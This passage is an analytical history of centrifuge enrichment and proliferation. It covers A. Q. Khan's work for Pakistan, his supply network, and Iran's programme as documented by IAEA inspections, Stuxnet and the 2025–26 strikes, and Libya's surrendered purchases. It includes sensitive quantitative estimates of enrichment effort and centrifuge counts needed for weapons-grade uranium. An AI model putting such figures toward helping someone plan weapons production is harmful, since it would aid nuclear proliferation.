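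The Commission began studying centrifuges in 1974, after India's first nuclear test, under the engineer Bashiruddin Mahmood. Ghulam Dastagir Alam, a theoretical physicist with a London doctorate, was working separately on electromagnetic separation and magnetic bearings at an air base near Rawalpindi, where several other physicists joined him. In 1976 the Commission asked Alam to review the drawings and components that Khan had brought, and he reported that they were incorrect and incomplete. By one account, his group had already spun its own centrifuge at 30,000 revolutions a minute that April. If so, Pakistan had a rotor turning within about four months of Khan's return and before Khan had a laboratory, though it still had to develop the rotor into a machine that could separate isotopes.

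On 31 July 1976 the government founded the Engineering Research Laboratories and put Khan in charge. The laboratory was mostly independent of the Commission, according to the American Nuclear Museum. Army engineers chose the site at Kahuta, in hills near Rawalpindi, partly because the work seemed too dangerous for a city. Alam and his colleagues moved there, and Tasneem Shah, a mathematician with an Oxford doctorate, joined them. For the first two years the laboratory relied on Urenco's approach, which caused problems. It lacked some mechanical parts and had not solved the equations that describe how a spinning rotor behaves. Alam and Shah worked on the mathematics. When the P-1 finally separated isotopes in 1978, Alam is supposed to have told his team, "Boys, we have achieved enrichment in Pakistan."

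Alam fell out with Khan in 1981, so accounts that favour Alam need as much caution as Khan's own. But Khan's letter to Veerman also suggests that the drawings were faulty, as Alam claimed, and Khan had no motive to advertise gaps in what he had brought home. Most likely, Khan contributed the starting design, the metallurgy, the supplier contacts and the management of a laboratory that could buy what it wanted, while Alam, Shah and their colleagues did much of the work of turning bad drawings into a running machine. The laboratory was still researching rotor balancing in 1987, when Khan co-wrote a published article on it.

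Pakistan also needed uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009) summarises a press account in which Khan travelled to Beijing for Mao's funeral in September 1976 and briefed Chinese nuclear officials on the technology he had stolen. Pakistan later helped China with an enrichment plant at Hanzhong, and China supplied uranium hexafluoride in return. If the account is right, Pakistan could supply its centrifuges before its own chemical plant worked properly.

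| Milestone | Date in Pakistan | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Design in hand | December 1975 | Firm for Khan's departure, but the drawings still needed correcting |
| First working machine | April 1978 at the latest | Fairly firm; the 1976 spin test does not show separation |
| First working cascade | Between 1978 and the early 1980s | Inferred from the dates on either side |
| Production plant | Early 1980s | Loose; reports from 1979 disagree |
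| Enough HEU for one weapon | About 1985 | Rests on later histories, within a year or two |

The reports on Kahuta show why the middle dates are so uncertain. According to Sublette (2002), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program*, US intelligence reported in March 1979 that the plant had been commissioned, but a few months later TIME's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* described a centrifuge factory still under construction. Perhaps a first hall was running while builders worked on the rest, or perhaps the intelligence was premature. Neither report gives the plant's output, which is needed to show that Pakistan had passed the fourth milestone. For the last milestone, the histories date the first highly enriched uranium to 1985 and the first uranium weapon core to 1986 or 1987.

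### How Pakistan bought the parts

Soon after his return, Khan set up a network of suppliers and middlemen, most of them in Europe. Stop Wapenhandel's *Key Khan network middleman convicted* describes how Slebos became one of them. He had bought titanium tubes and studied underwater welding for the Dutch navy, and through that job got to know a firm that specialised in treating metal with explosives. He had met Khan through his visits to FDO, and Khan later needed somebody in the Netherlands to find and ship goods.

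A Western government would have stopped an order for a centrifuge, but Pakistan's buyers ordered tubes, bearings, inverters (frequency converters) and other goods with ordinary uses, and in the mid-1970s many of these needed no licence. As an example, Brinkhorst told the Tweede Kamer that the electronics company Philips had sold spare parts for cooling machines to a chemical firm in Islamabad. Factories, laboratories and cattle breeders use such machines, and Philips sold hundreds a year around the world. No one asked whether the chemical firm was a front until much later.

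FDO also kept dealing with Khan. A lawyer who defended the firm recalled that prosecutors had investigated it for sending parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was supposedly there on holiday. *WOB*, an index of released papers on the Stop Wapenhandel website, lists a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan among the attachments to the 1979 inquiry. Khan was ordering from former colleagues who knew and liked him, and he knew exactly what they made.

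Governments were also watching for reprocessing, the way to a plutonium bomb, rather than for centrifuges. A British Foreign Office file from 1979, summarised in NonPro Archive's *Pages 13-15 from FCO 37 /2114* (2023), records that the Americans were making parallel approaches to other governments, but with a focus on reprocessing. Washington found out only in 1978 that Pakistan was also moving quickly towards a centrifuge plant, a discovery that the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* calls belated.

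Purchases of inverters exposed the programme. Pakistan had bought some from the British arm of the American company Emerson Electric in 1977 and then tried to buy more. WISE International says that an anonymous source, which it believes was Israeli intelligence, tipped off a British member of parliament. Britain introduced a new export control to stop the next shipment and asked other supplier countries not to take over the order. According to a summary of another file, NonPro Archive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023), the Foreign Office recognised that Pakistan already had the technology to make inverters itself, and thought that a delay might be the best available outcome.

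In late 1978 Britain and the United States began a secret campaign to persuade other governments to block "gray area" goods, which the control lists did not clearly cover. The telegrams that the National Security Archive obtained describe secret Pakistani purchasing organisations but never mention Khan. A US intelligence or diplomatic report from 1978 that might say more about him has disappeared, leaving a gap in the American record similar to the one in the Dutch record. The historian William Burr told Dawn that he feared the report had been destroyed.

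Results varied from country to country. In February 1979 Dutch officials told the US Embassy in The Hague (1979) that Pakistan had approached West German firms without success and that Khan had visited Europe since his departure. They also discussed Pakistan's interest in bearings from a Swiss company. A year later a Dutch report to parliament disclosed that 6,500 tubes of a special hard steel had gone to Pakistan from the Netherlands. The US Embassy in The Hague did not report who had supplied them until September 1980, in *The Khan Affair* (1980). Even at three tubes per centrifuge, the shipments would have been enough for more than 2,000 machines, close to the number of P-1s needed for one weapon a year. Pakistan was evidently buying for a production plant when it had barely got individual machines to work.

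Few suppliers were punished. Dutch economic inspectors checked Urenco's suppliers in 1979 and found one company, Van Doorne's Transmissie, and one person worth pursuing. Courts acquitted the company in September 1984 and FDO two months later. In July 1985 a court sentenced Slebos to twelve months for illegal exports. The United States sanctioned Pakistan in 1979 under the Symington amendment, which restricts aid to countries importing enrichment technology. But the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the United States needed Pakistan as an ally. In July 1982, when American intelligence saw clandestine buying pick up again, President Reagan sent General Vernon Walters to confront Pakistan's ruler, Zia ul-Haq. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes officials who worried that publicity about the purchases could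 endanger American aid. The purchasing network survived, and part of it later turned to exports.

### What the theft saved

The official Dutch inquiry estimated the time as "considerable" but gave no number. Considering the machine and the suppliers separately makes a rough numerical estimate possible.

The drawings Khan took saved Pakistan little time, and perhaps none, in building a first working centrifuge. Pakistan first enriched uranium 28 months after he left with them. That is no faster than Kemp's two-year average for a simple home-made centrifuge, and Pakistan had begun its own work in 1974. But the drawings did give Pakistan a better machine. If a home-made centrifuge had only matched the one Zippe built in Virginia, Pakistan would have needed about 11,000 of them to produce material for one weapon a year, more than four times the number of P-1s needed if they worked as rated. Much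 of that advantage depended on running the P-1s well, as Iran's later output shows.

The knowledge of suppliers probably saved more time. It let Pakistan order the right goods from the right firms in 1977 and 1978, before most governments were looking for them. Without it, engineers would have had to work out what to specify and who could make it, and by the time they were ready to buy, Britain and the United States would have been warning suppliers off. Two or three years seems a reasonable guess for that delay, and five is possible if the controls had then worked well. By Kemp's comparison, however, the stolen design may have slowed Pakistan down. A fair range for the overall effect is therefore from a small delay to a saving of about five years, with two or three years most likely. Even so, Pakistan needed nine or ten years from Khan's departure to make enough highly enriched uranium for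 a weapon.

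## From Pakistan to Iran: evidence from international inspections

Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the IAEA had no right to inspect Kahuta. Iran had joined, and its safeguards agreement, in force since May 1974, required it to declare its nuclear material and let the agency check it. Iran still hid its centrifuge work for about eighteen years, until an exile group revealed the plant at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors then spent years interviewing participants, reading shipping papers and wiping surfaces for uranium dust, and they reported their findings to the agency's Board of Governors. The dates for Iran are therefore more reliable than those for Pakistan, although many began as Iranian statements that inspectors could only check for consistency.

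### The offer of 1987

Iran first tried to buy nuclear technology openly. By its own account, contracts with Western suppliers worth about $10 billion came to nothing after the 1979 revolution, and in the mid-1980s Argentina, China, India and the Soviet Union failed to provide the research reactors it wanted. It then turned to the black market for enrichment technology. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) cites a letter of 28 February 1987 in which the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation told the prime minister that the work "should be treated fully confidentially". The prime minister endorsed the letter within a week.

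Only one handwritten page survives from the sellers' offer. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) lists its contents: a disassembled sample centrifuge, with drawings and specifications; plans and calculations for a complete plant; and materials for 2,000 machines. The sellers also offered vacuum equipment, electric drives, and equipment for turning enriched uranium back into metal and casting it. At the P-1's rated output, 2,000 machines would do in a year about four-fifths of the enrichment work needed for one weapon.

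Iran told the IAEA (2005) that it had taken only some parts of one or two dismantled centrifuges, with the drawings and specifications. It said the sellers had offered the casting equipment on their own initiative and never delivered it. But Iran also had a 15-page document on making uranium metal and casting it into hemispheres, the shape of half a bomb core. Iran said this had arrived unrequested with the centrifuge papers. Inspectors found no sign that anyone had followed the instructions.

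Iran's claim that it bought so little is hard to prove. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Criticizes Iran Cooperation*, in 2005 the American ambassador to the IAEA cited press reports that the parties had meant the 1987 deal to be the first of many phases. But by late 2007, after interviewing members of the supply network and studying purchasing records, inspectors had concluded that Iran's account of the purchase was consistent with what they knew.

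### Ten slow years

Iran said that only three researchers worked on the centrifuge for the first six years. It said they studied how the machine behaved, how to assemble it and how to make its parts in Iran, and never asked the sellers for technical help. The war with Iraq, which lasted until August 1988, may partly explain why the team was so small. But Iran was accused of hiding a weapons programme, so it also had reason to make its early work look small. The IAEA called Iran's description "not inconsistent" with its own findings, which is weaker than confirming it.

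The second sale began in 1993. According to Iran, someone from the network made an oral offer to an employee of a company that bought computers for the state planning organisation, and the offer eventually reached the atomic energy organisation. Members of the network gave inspectors a different account of how the deal began. There is less doubt about what Iran received. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) records that between 1994 and 1996 Iran received parts for 500 P-1 centrifuges and a second, apparently identical, set of drawings. Inspectors later concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these items.

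Inspectors had to piece together the dates of Iran's early dealings with the sellers. Iran first said that its representatives had met the sellers in October 1994, but its shipping papers dated the first delivery to January of that year. After checking one representative's passport, Iran reported two earlier trips, in August and December 1993. When inspectors saw the passport in August 2005, the stamps appeared to confirm these trips. The shipping papers, however, gave no details of the consignments' contents.

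Many of the parts were bad. The network had to send new bellows in 1997 because the first ones were of poor quality. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran's engineers had concentrated on getting a centrifuge to run and had suffered many crashes, which they blamed on the components. The components were probably only part of the cause, since technicians who had not yet learned to wear gloves would have wrecked good rotors too.

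In August 2003 Iran also said that it had obtained about 2,000 components abroad during this period. That would be four for each of the 500 machines, so either the sets were far from complete or, more likely, the figure was much too low, because Iran was still concealing a good deal at the time. Iran also said that it had received no foreign help with assembly or training, but its representatives held 13 official meetings with the network between 1994 and 1999 and discussed technical problems. Such advice can supply some tacit knowledge, though less than a visiting engineer could.

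### The P-2 drawings

At a meeting in Dubai in 1996, the network gave Iran a full set of general drawings for the P-2 as compensation for the poor-quality P-1 parts. Key members of the network confirmed this to the IAEA. Iran said it did nothing with the drawings until 2002 because it was short of specialists and still struggling with the simpler P-1.

Early in 2002 the atomic energy organisation hired the owner of a private company in Tehran to develop the P-2. He decided that Iran could not make maraging-steel cylinders with bellows, so he built seven shorter rotors of carbon composite instead and tested them mechanically, without uranium. He also acquired 150 suitable magnets and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled.

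He had redesigned the rotor so soon after first seeing the drawings in 2002 that inspectors suspected others had already been working on it. One innocent explanation is that he had chosen the simpler kind of rotor. For several years the agency said that it lacked assurance about what Iran had done before 2002. By November 2007 inspectors had no credible purchasing evidence that Iran had acquired P-2 machines or parts in those earlier years. This ruled out a large secret purchase more convincingly than it ruled out design work by a few engineers with a computer.

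### First enrichment, and exposure

The work sped up once Iran assigned more people to it. Between 1997 and 2002 engineers assembled and tested P-1s in a Tehran workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, which belonged to the atomic energy organisation. They ran a machine with xenon, a harmless gas, in 1998 and with uranium hexafluoride in 1999, twelve years after the first drawings. In 2002 they fed the uranium gas into as many as 19 machines. The highest enrichment they reported was 1.2 percent, less than twice the natural level.

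By then Iran had begun building on a much larger scale. In 2001 it started work at Natanz on a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000. When Iran acknowledged the site in February 2003, it said that the programme had begun only in 1997 and was based on published research and computer simulation, without any uranium tests. The agency's centrifuge experts told the Board that nobody could have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way.

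In March 2003 Iranian officials refused inspectors entry to one of the Kalaye buildings, saying that it was a storeroom and that the keys were unavailable. By August workers had renovated the building. Officials said that the old centrifuges had been scrapped, but they were in storage elsewhere in Tehran. They also blamed leaking valves for the loss of 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride that engineers had used to test centrifuges. In August Iran gave an earlier start date for the programme, 1985, and in October it admitted testing centrifuges with uranium.

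Inspectors took about 300 dust samples by wiping surfaces at workshops, storage sites and Natanz, and laboratories measured the enrichment of individual uranium particles. If Iran had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2 percent, the samples should have contained no particles above that level. They contained particles enriched up to about 70 percent, with clusters near 36 and 54 percent.

Iran said the dust had arrived on used foreign parts. The samples gave this some support, because imported components carried both highly and low-enriched particles, while those made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched ones. In May 2005 another country, unnamed by the agency but almost certainly Pakistan, supplied centrifuge components for comparison. The dust on them tended to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched particles. So the samples first showed that Iran's declaration was incomplete,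 then helped to clear Iran of the more serious suspicion that it had secretly made weapons-grade or near-weapons-grade uranium.

Sampling is much less useful for establishing when a machine ran or how many people worked on it. To find that out, inspectors relied on interviews, passports and the personal notebooks of the man who had led the research from 1992 to 2001. This evidence did not show what the leadership wanted the centrifuges for, and in 2007 the IAEA said it still could not draw conclusions about the original purpose of parts of the programme.

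### Suspension, and the first cascades at Natanz

In June 2003 Iran fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge at the Natanz pilot plant, and in August it began testing ten linked machines. A cascade of 164 centrifuges was nearly ready in October, but that month Iran promised the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend enrichment. The suspension took effect on 10 November, and the new cascade stood idle.

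The suspension was narrower than the Europeans wanted. In September 2004 the Board complained that Iran had done much less than the agency understood it to have promised, and Iran went on preparing its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan. According to Langenbach, Iran told the agency on 1 August 2005 that it would resume conversion. The Europeans presented a proposal for a longer settlement four days later. Iran restarted enrichment work early in 2006, and in April it announced that a 164-machine cascade had enriched uranium to about 3.5 percent. The agreement had delayed the cascade by a little over two years, but work on the gas to feed it continued for much of that time.

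Iran then expanded the main plant quickly. On 3 November 2007 inspectors verified that it held eighteen cascades of 164 centrifuges, 2,952 in all, and that Iran had fed gas into every one. The plant was running below the rate its design implied. Iran said it had enriched uranium to 4.8 percent uranium-235, but the highest level the agency had measured was 4.0 percent.

| Milestone | Date in Iran | How certain |
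|---|---|---|
| Design in hand | 1987 | Firm; network members and documents agree |
| First working machine | 1999 | Iran's account of its first uranium test |
| First working cascade | 2003 for ten machines, 2006 for 164 | Firm for the tests; full cascade announced in April 2006 |
| Production plant | 2007 | Firm; inspectors counted the cascades |
| Enough HEU for one weapon | 2022 | Counts uranium enriched to 60 percent, not 90 |

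Iran took about twenty years to get from drawings to a production plant. For roughly half of that time, it had a small team and faulty parts. Serious work took about eight more years, not counting the suspension. We can only guess how much faster Iran would have gone with a larger team in 1987.

The last date in the table mostly reflects Iran's policy. At 0.5 to 0.8 SWU per machine per year, the 2,952 centrifuges of 2007 could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in roughly two to three and a half years. Iran chose instead to make low-enriched uranium under inspection, and didn't begin enriching any of that uranium to 20 percent until 2010.

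### Sabotage, a deal and better machines

Stuxnet, a computer worm that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, attacked the equipment that controlled the centrifuges' speed. It drove the rotors too fast, then slowed them sharply back through their dangerous speed, while operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered the worm in June 2010. A few months earlier, Iran had removed about 1,000 IR-1s at Natanz, around a tenth of those it had installed.

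Stuxnet probably broke many of these centrifuges, but IR-1s also broke without sabotage. Inspectors could count the machines installed and removed and measure the uranium the plant produced, but they could not tell why a rotor had failed. Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from almost nothing to about two years. The low end seems more accurate for the plant as a whole, since production of enriched uranium continued and soon rose.

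The nuclear deal of July 2015 restricted the programme more. Iran agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent and to use only about 5,000 IR-1s to do so. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. Sabotage then seems to have hastened Iran's move to 60 percent enrichment. In April 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged many centrifuges. Iran blamed Israel and began enriching to that level within a week.

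Iran was also using better machines by then. The IR-2, which it tested in 2008, had a short carbon-fibre rotor, like the contractor's 2002 design. The larger IR-2m followed, and later the IR-4 and IR-6, also with carbon-fibre rotors. None of these was simply a copy of what the network had sold, because using carbon fibre avoided the need for the P-2's steel rotor tubes. Each new machine did several times the work of an IR-1.

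In November 2024, after the Board had criticised its cooperation, Iran announced that it would quadruple its monthly production of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* That month Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2024) judged in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran's ability to produce weapons-grade uranium had already grown since August. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a weapon, and about 42 kilograms of 60 percent material contains that much. Iran passed that amount in 2022. By 13 June 2025 it had 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten weapons if it enriched the uranium further.

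### What the strikes destroyed

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The attacks ended two days later. The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that satellite images during that campaign showed new damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz.

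Until the 2025 attacks, Iran did all its declared enrichment at two plants at Natanz and a third inside a mountain at Fordow. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that they disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left no identifiable way to make weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials also say enrichment has stopped because of the damage. In December, the Israeli research institute INSS (2025) reported that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, had seen no satellite evidence that enrichment had resumed.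 But satellites would be unlikely to detect a small plant in a tunnel, because centrifuges need little power and space.

The uranium may have survived the 2025 attacks better than the centrifuges did. According to The Express Tribune (2026), the agency and Western governments believe that much of the 60 percent stock is intact, and that Iran kept much of its highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan that appears to have survived. Grossi thought that all the 60 percent uranium had stayed at the sites that were hit, but satellite images from early 2026 showed regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance. At the start of the attacks, Iran told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials, but it has not explained what they were.

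If the stock survives, Iran would need far fewer than 22,000 centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes only about 2 SWU per kilogram of product if the plant discards its waste at 20 percent, compared with 193 when starting from natural uranium. The 25 kilograms for one weapon would take under 60 SWU. In principle, the 164 IR-1s in a single early Natanz cascade could do that in about five months, and better machines would take much less time.

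Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges it has left. In 2014, inspectors could still visit the workshops that made rotors and assembled centrifuges (IAEA, 2014). They have had no access since February 2021, and Iran also removed the agency's cameras in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) says it cannot restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran has made since.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. They do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks Iran was putting it inside the Isfahan tunnels. The institute suggests Iran could also rebuild its centrifuge programme, from making parts to enriching uranium, in a separate tunnel complex at Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz.

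Iran would rebuild with knowledge that bombing can reduce but not easily remove. Israel killed more than ten nuclear scientists in June 2025, and some of their experience will be hard to replace. But while the programme once depended on three researchers with imperfect drawings, many engineers and technicians have now built thousands of IR-1s and several newer types over a quarter of a century, and they know which parts fail. They would still need workshops, carbon fibre, high-strength metals and uranium gas, and the Isfahan plant that supplied the gas was among the sites hit. With those inputs, and without further attacks, they could probably build a plant the size of the one inspectors saw in 2007 in much less than the twenty years the first one took.

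By November 2026, inspectors had not seen Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium for seventeen months, although under the agency's guidelines they should check such material every month. The only site they had visited since the previous June was the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

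## Libya and the suppliers: evidence from surrendered equipment and prosecutions

Libya is the only one of Khan's customers that handed over what it had bought. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, and by early March 2004 its centrifuges and parts were in the United States, where inspectors could count them. Police and prosecutors in several countries pursued the suppliers. As a result, the goods, workshops and middlemen are better documented for the Libyan sale than for any other, though it is much less clear who in Pakistan knew about it.

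### From buying to selling

Khan had built his network in the 1970s to buy for Pakistan. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe how the same people gradually began to export as well. Exports made money and kept Khan's foreign partners in business. Albright and Hinderstein think he also acted out of pan-Islamism and hostility to Western controls on nuclear technology. The technical articles he published in the late 1980s may have been partly advertising.

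The network needed few new people to supply Libya. Gerhard Wisser, a German engineer, ran Krisch Engineering in Randburg, South Africa. The South African official Abdul Minty told the IAEA's board in *A Minty on illicit international nuclear weapons proliferation network* (2007) that Wisser and his Swiss colleague Daniel Geiges had supplied controlled nuclear equipment to Pakistan between 1986 and 1995. Work on Libya's plant began in 1999. Krisch had long been the local agent for Leybold Heraeus, a German maker of vacuum equipment, where Gotthard Lerch had worked in the 1970s and early 1980s. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss mechanical engineer, had known Khan since the 1970s and had sold him equipment for Pakistan's programme.

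Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan, organised the Libyan order. He took over his family's company in Dubai in 1985 and won contracts to sell air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. According to the Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004), he got to know Khan and the European middlemen through this business. He said his first job for Khan was to ship used centrifuges to Iran in 1994 or 1995.

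Tahir also told the police that the network was loose and had no head or deputy head. Others had accused him of being the deputy, so he had a motive to say this. The network's size is easier to establish than its structure. In *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, Albright and Rietz put the number of key people at more than 50, and the IAEA lists 13 countries in which firms or individuals made or shipped goods for Libya's main order.

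### The workshops

Khan had ordered mostly from established European firms for Pakistan's program, but to supply Libya the network commissioned many of the parts from workshops in countries with capable industry and weaker export controls, and collected them in Dubai.

| Place | Main people | Contribution to Libya's plant |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai | Tahir | Orders, payments and forwarding |
| Malaysia | Urs Tinner, Friedrich's son | Stationary aluminium parts |
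| Switzerland | Friedrich Tinner and his son Marco; Lerch | Valves and machine tools from the Tinners; gas-handling systems, which Lerch arranged through South Africa |
| Turkey | Two engineers named by Tahir | Motors, power supplies and magnets |
| South Africa | Wisser, Geiges and Johan Meyer | Systems for feeding gas into the cascades and drawing it off |

Dubai was useful because its free zone carried out few meaningful checks on goods in transit. Malaysia did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common export controls. South Africa and Turkey did, but Albright and Hinderstein found that neither had enforced the controls adequately.

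The Malaysian factory belonged to Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, a company with about 30 permanent staff whose parent company served the oil industry. Tahir gave it a single order worth about 13 million ringgit, roughly $3.4 million at the time. Between December 2002 and August 2003, SCOPE sent 14 types of component to Dubai in four shipments. The staff thought the parts were for oil and gas equipment. Urs Tinner, who joined as a technical consultant in April 2002, took back his drawings for each component as soon as it was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he reportedly took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file with him.

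The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what they were making. This finding was convenient, because the prime minister's son controlled the company. Dawn's *Malaysia to investigate N-related supply* (2004) reports that the prime minister had already called the parts "generic" when he promised an investigation. Albright and Hinderstein also thought the owners seemed unaware, but they relied on the same police inquiry. The finding is believable because Malaysian nuclear specialists who looked at photographs of the parts could not say for certain that they belonged to a centrifuge.

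The South Africans are less likely to have been unaware of what the equipment was for. In September 2004 investigators searched Tradefin Engineering, where Meyer had built the gas-handling systems, and found equipment matching entries on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list. Meyer admitted that he knew it was for an enrichment plant. He said he had been working for Krisch, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him in return for his evidence. Wisser and Geiges maintained that the systems were for purifying water. Tradefin had also tried and failed to make the P-2's maraging-steel rotors.

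### What Libya ordered

Libya had been trying to enrich uranium for years before it became Khan's largest customer. In the early 1980s it hired a foreign expert, who worked with Libyan technicians until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. In January 1984 Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell him the technology. By Libya's account, the official decided that the country had neither the industry nor the trained people to use it.

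Libya and the Khan network resumed talks in 1989, and in January 1991 Libya received some P-1 drawings and components. Libyan officials thought the information was worth less than they had paid. In 1992 the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya, which stopped the rest of the deal. Much of the equipment stayed in storage in Dubai, and Iran later received some of it.

Libya left these early dealings out of the four-page history it gave inspectors in December 2003. Although Libya had given up its programme and let inspectors go wherever they asked, the IAEA learned of the dealings only in 2007, from members of the network. Libya then supplied the details. The agency describes Libya's account of the main P-2 order as "consistent" with its own findings, because it could check equipment, shipping papers and payments. It describes the account of the 1980s and early 1990s only as "not inconsistent",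 because most of the paperwork from that period was missing.

In July 1995 Libya decided to revive the programme. Two years later it received 20 assembled P-1s and most of the parts for 200 more, but not their rotors or magnets. It reported a first successful test of a single machine by October 2000, then began to install cascades of 9, 19 and 64 centrifuges. None of the cascades was complete in April 2002, when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons.

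Libya's main order was for P-2 centrifuges. It received two sample machines in September 2000 and ordered 5,000, later raising the order to 10,000. It also ordered the piping, vacuum equipment, drives and feed systems for a complete plant. At 5 SWU a year each, 10,000 P-2s could produce enough highly enriched uranium for about ten weapons a year, which matches Albright and Hinderstein's estimate. At roughly 100 components per machine, the network had to supply about a million parts.

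Libya also bought a machine workshop, which the network called Project 1001. It was originally meant for replacing broken centrifuges or adding more. Albright and Hinderstein suggest that Libya may later have planned to make the P-2 components there, including any the network could not deliver. According to Tahir, seven or eight Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn to operate one of the machines.

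In late 2001 or early 2002 the network gave Libya documents on how to design and build a nuclear weapon. Albright and Hinderstein think Pakistan received the information from China in the early 1980s. The documents included handwritten English notes on lectures by Chinese weapons experts. Some of the notes mocked Munir Khan, who ran the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and was A.Q. Khan's rival, so the note-takers probably worked for A.Q. Khan. The warhead in the design weighed about 500 kilograms and was too large for Libya's Scud missiles.

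Libya said it had never studied the documents or checked whether they were any good. The IAEA found this surprising, given how much effort Libya was putting into enrichment. But the agency's inspectors visited military institutes, universities and missile workshops and found no sign of weapons development, and they judged that Libya could not have made the components.

The total price is unknown. Libya gave the IAEA detailed information about its payments, but the agency did not publish a figure. Swiss judges presented evidence that the Tinners had received 22.5 million francs from Tahir. South Africa confiscated 2.8 million euros and 6 million rand from Wisser, though some of that money may have come from his work for Pakistan. Even with SCOPE's contract added, these sums do not give the cost of the plant, because they leave out the shares of Khan, Tahir and most of the suppliers.

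### What had arrived and what was missing

Inspectors examined the P-2 components in January 2004 and found them still in unopened boxes. There were a great many, but none were rotors or other rotating parts from the main order. The systems for feeding and withdrawing the gas had not arrived either. Libyan engineers had gone to another African country, evidently South Africa, to study the full set of supporting equipment for the 10,000 machines, but the suppliers never shipped it.

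The plant would also have run short of uranium hexafluoride. Libya had discussed buying 20 tonnes of the gas from the network and received about 2. A plant whose waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235 needs roughly 8 tonnes of gas to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, so Libya had enough for about a quarter of a weapon. The full 20 tonnes would have fed a plant of 10,000 P-2s for about three months.

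Between 1978 and 1981, Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate from Niger, enough for more than 200 weapons, but it had no means of turning the concentrate into uranium hexafluoride gas. In the 1980s it had ordered a modular conversion plant from a Japanese company, but the plant came without assembly instructions or the equipment for making the gas. Libya tested the plant without uranium and never put it into operation.

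Inspectors also found traces of highly enriched uranium on the centrifuges, as they had in Iran. Like Iran, Libya said the traces came from used imported equipment, and the 2005 comparison with Pakistani components supported this. The gas in Libya's cylinders contained natural or depleted uranium, although the Malaysian police, citing Tahir, described it as enriched. Libya said it had never put uranium into a centrifuge, and the agency found nothing to contradict its statement that it had produced no enriched uranium.

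| Milestone | Date in Libya | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Design in hand | January 1991 | Libya's account; a full set of drawings followed later |
| First working machine | Not reached | A P-1 ran by October 2000, but without uranium |
| First working cascade | Not reached | Inspectors accept that none was complete |
| Production plant | Not reached | Firm; the P-2s had no rotors |
| Enough HEU for one weapon | Not reached | Firm |

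### Why the purchases did not make a plant

Libya had money, two compact discs with full drawings of the P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, manuals for assembling and testing them, and a warehouse full of parts. Most obviously, it lacked rotors, and it could not solve that problem by paying more.

Libya also lacked people who knew how to run centrifuges. Foreign experts had taught its engineers welding, gas handling, quality control, power systems and computerised machining at sites in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East. But according to Libya, nobody had given them practical training in assembling or operating a centrifuge. This lack of training slowed the P-1 work. Libya received 20 assembled machines in 1997 and took about three years to report a successful test of one. Pakistan needed 28 months to build a machine that separated isotopes, even though it had started from faulty drawings.

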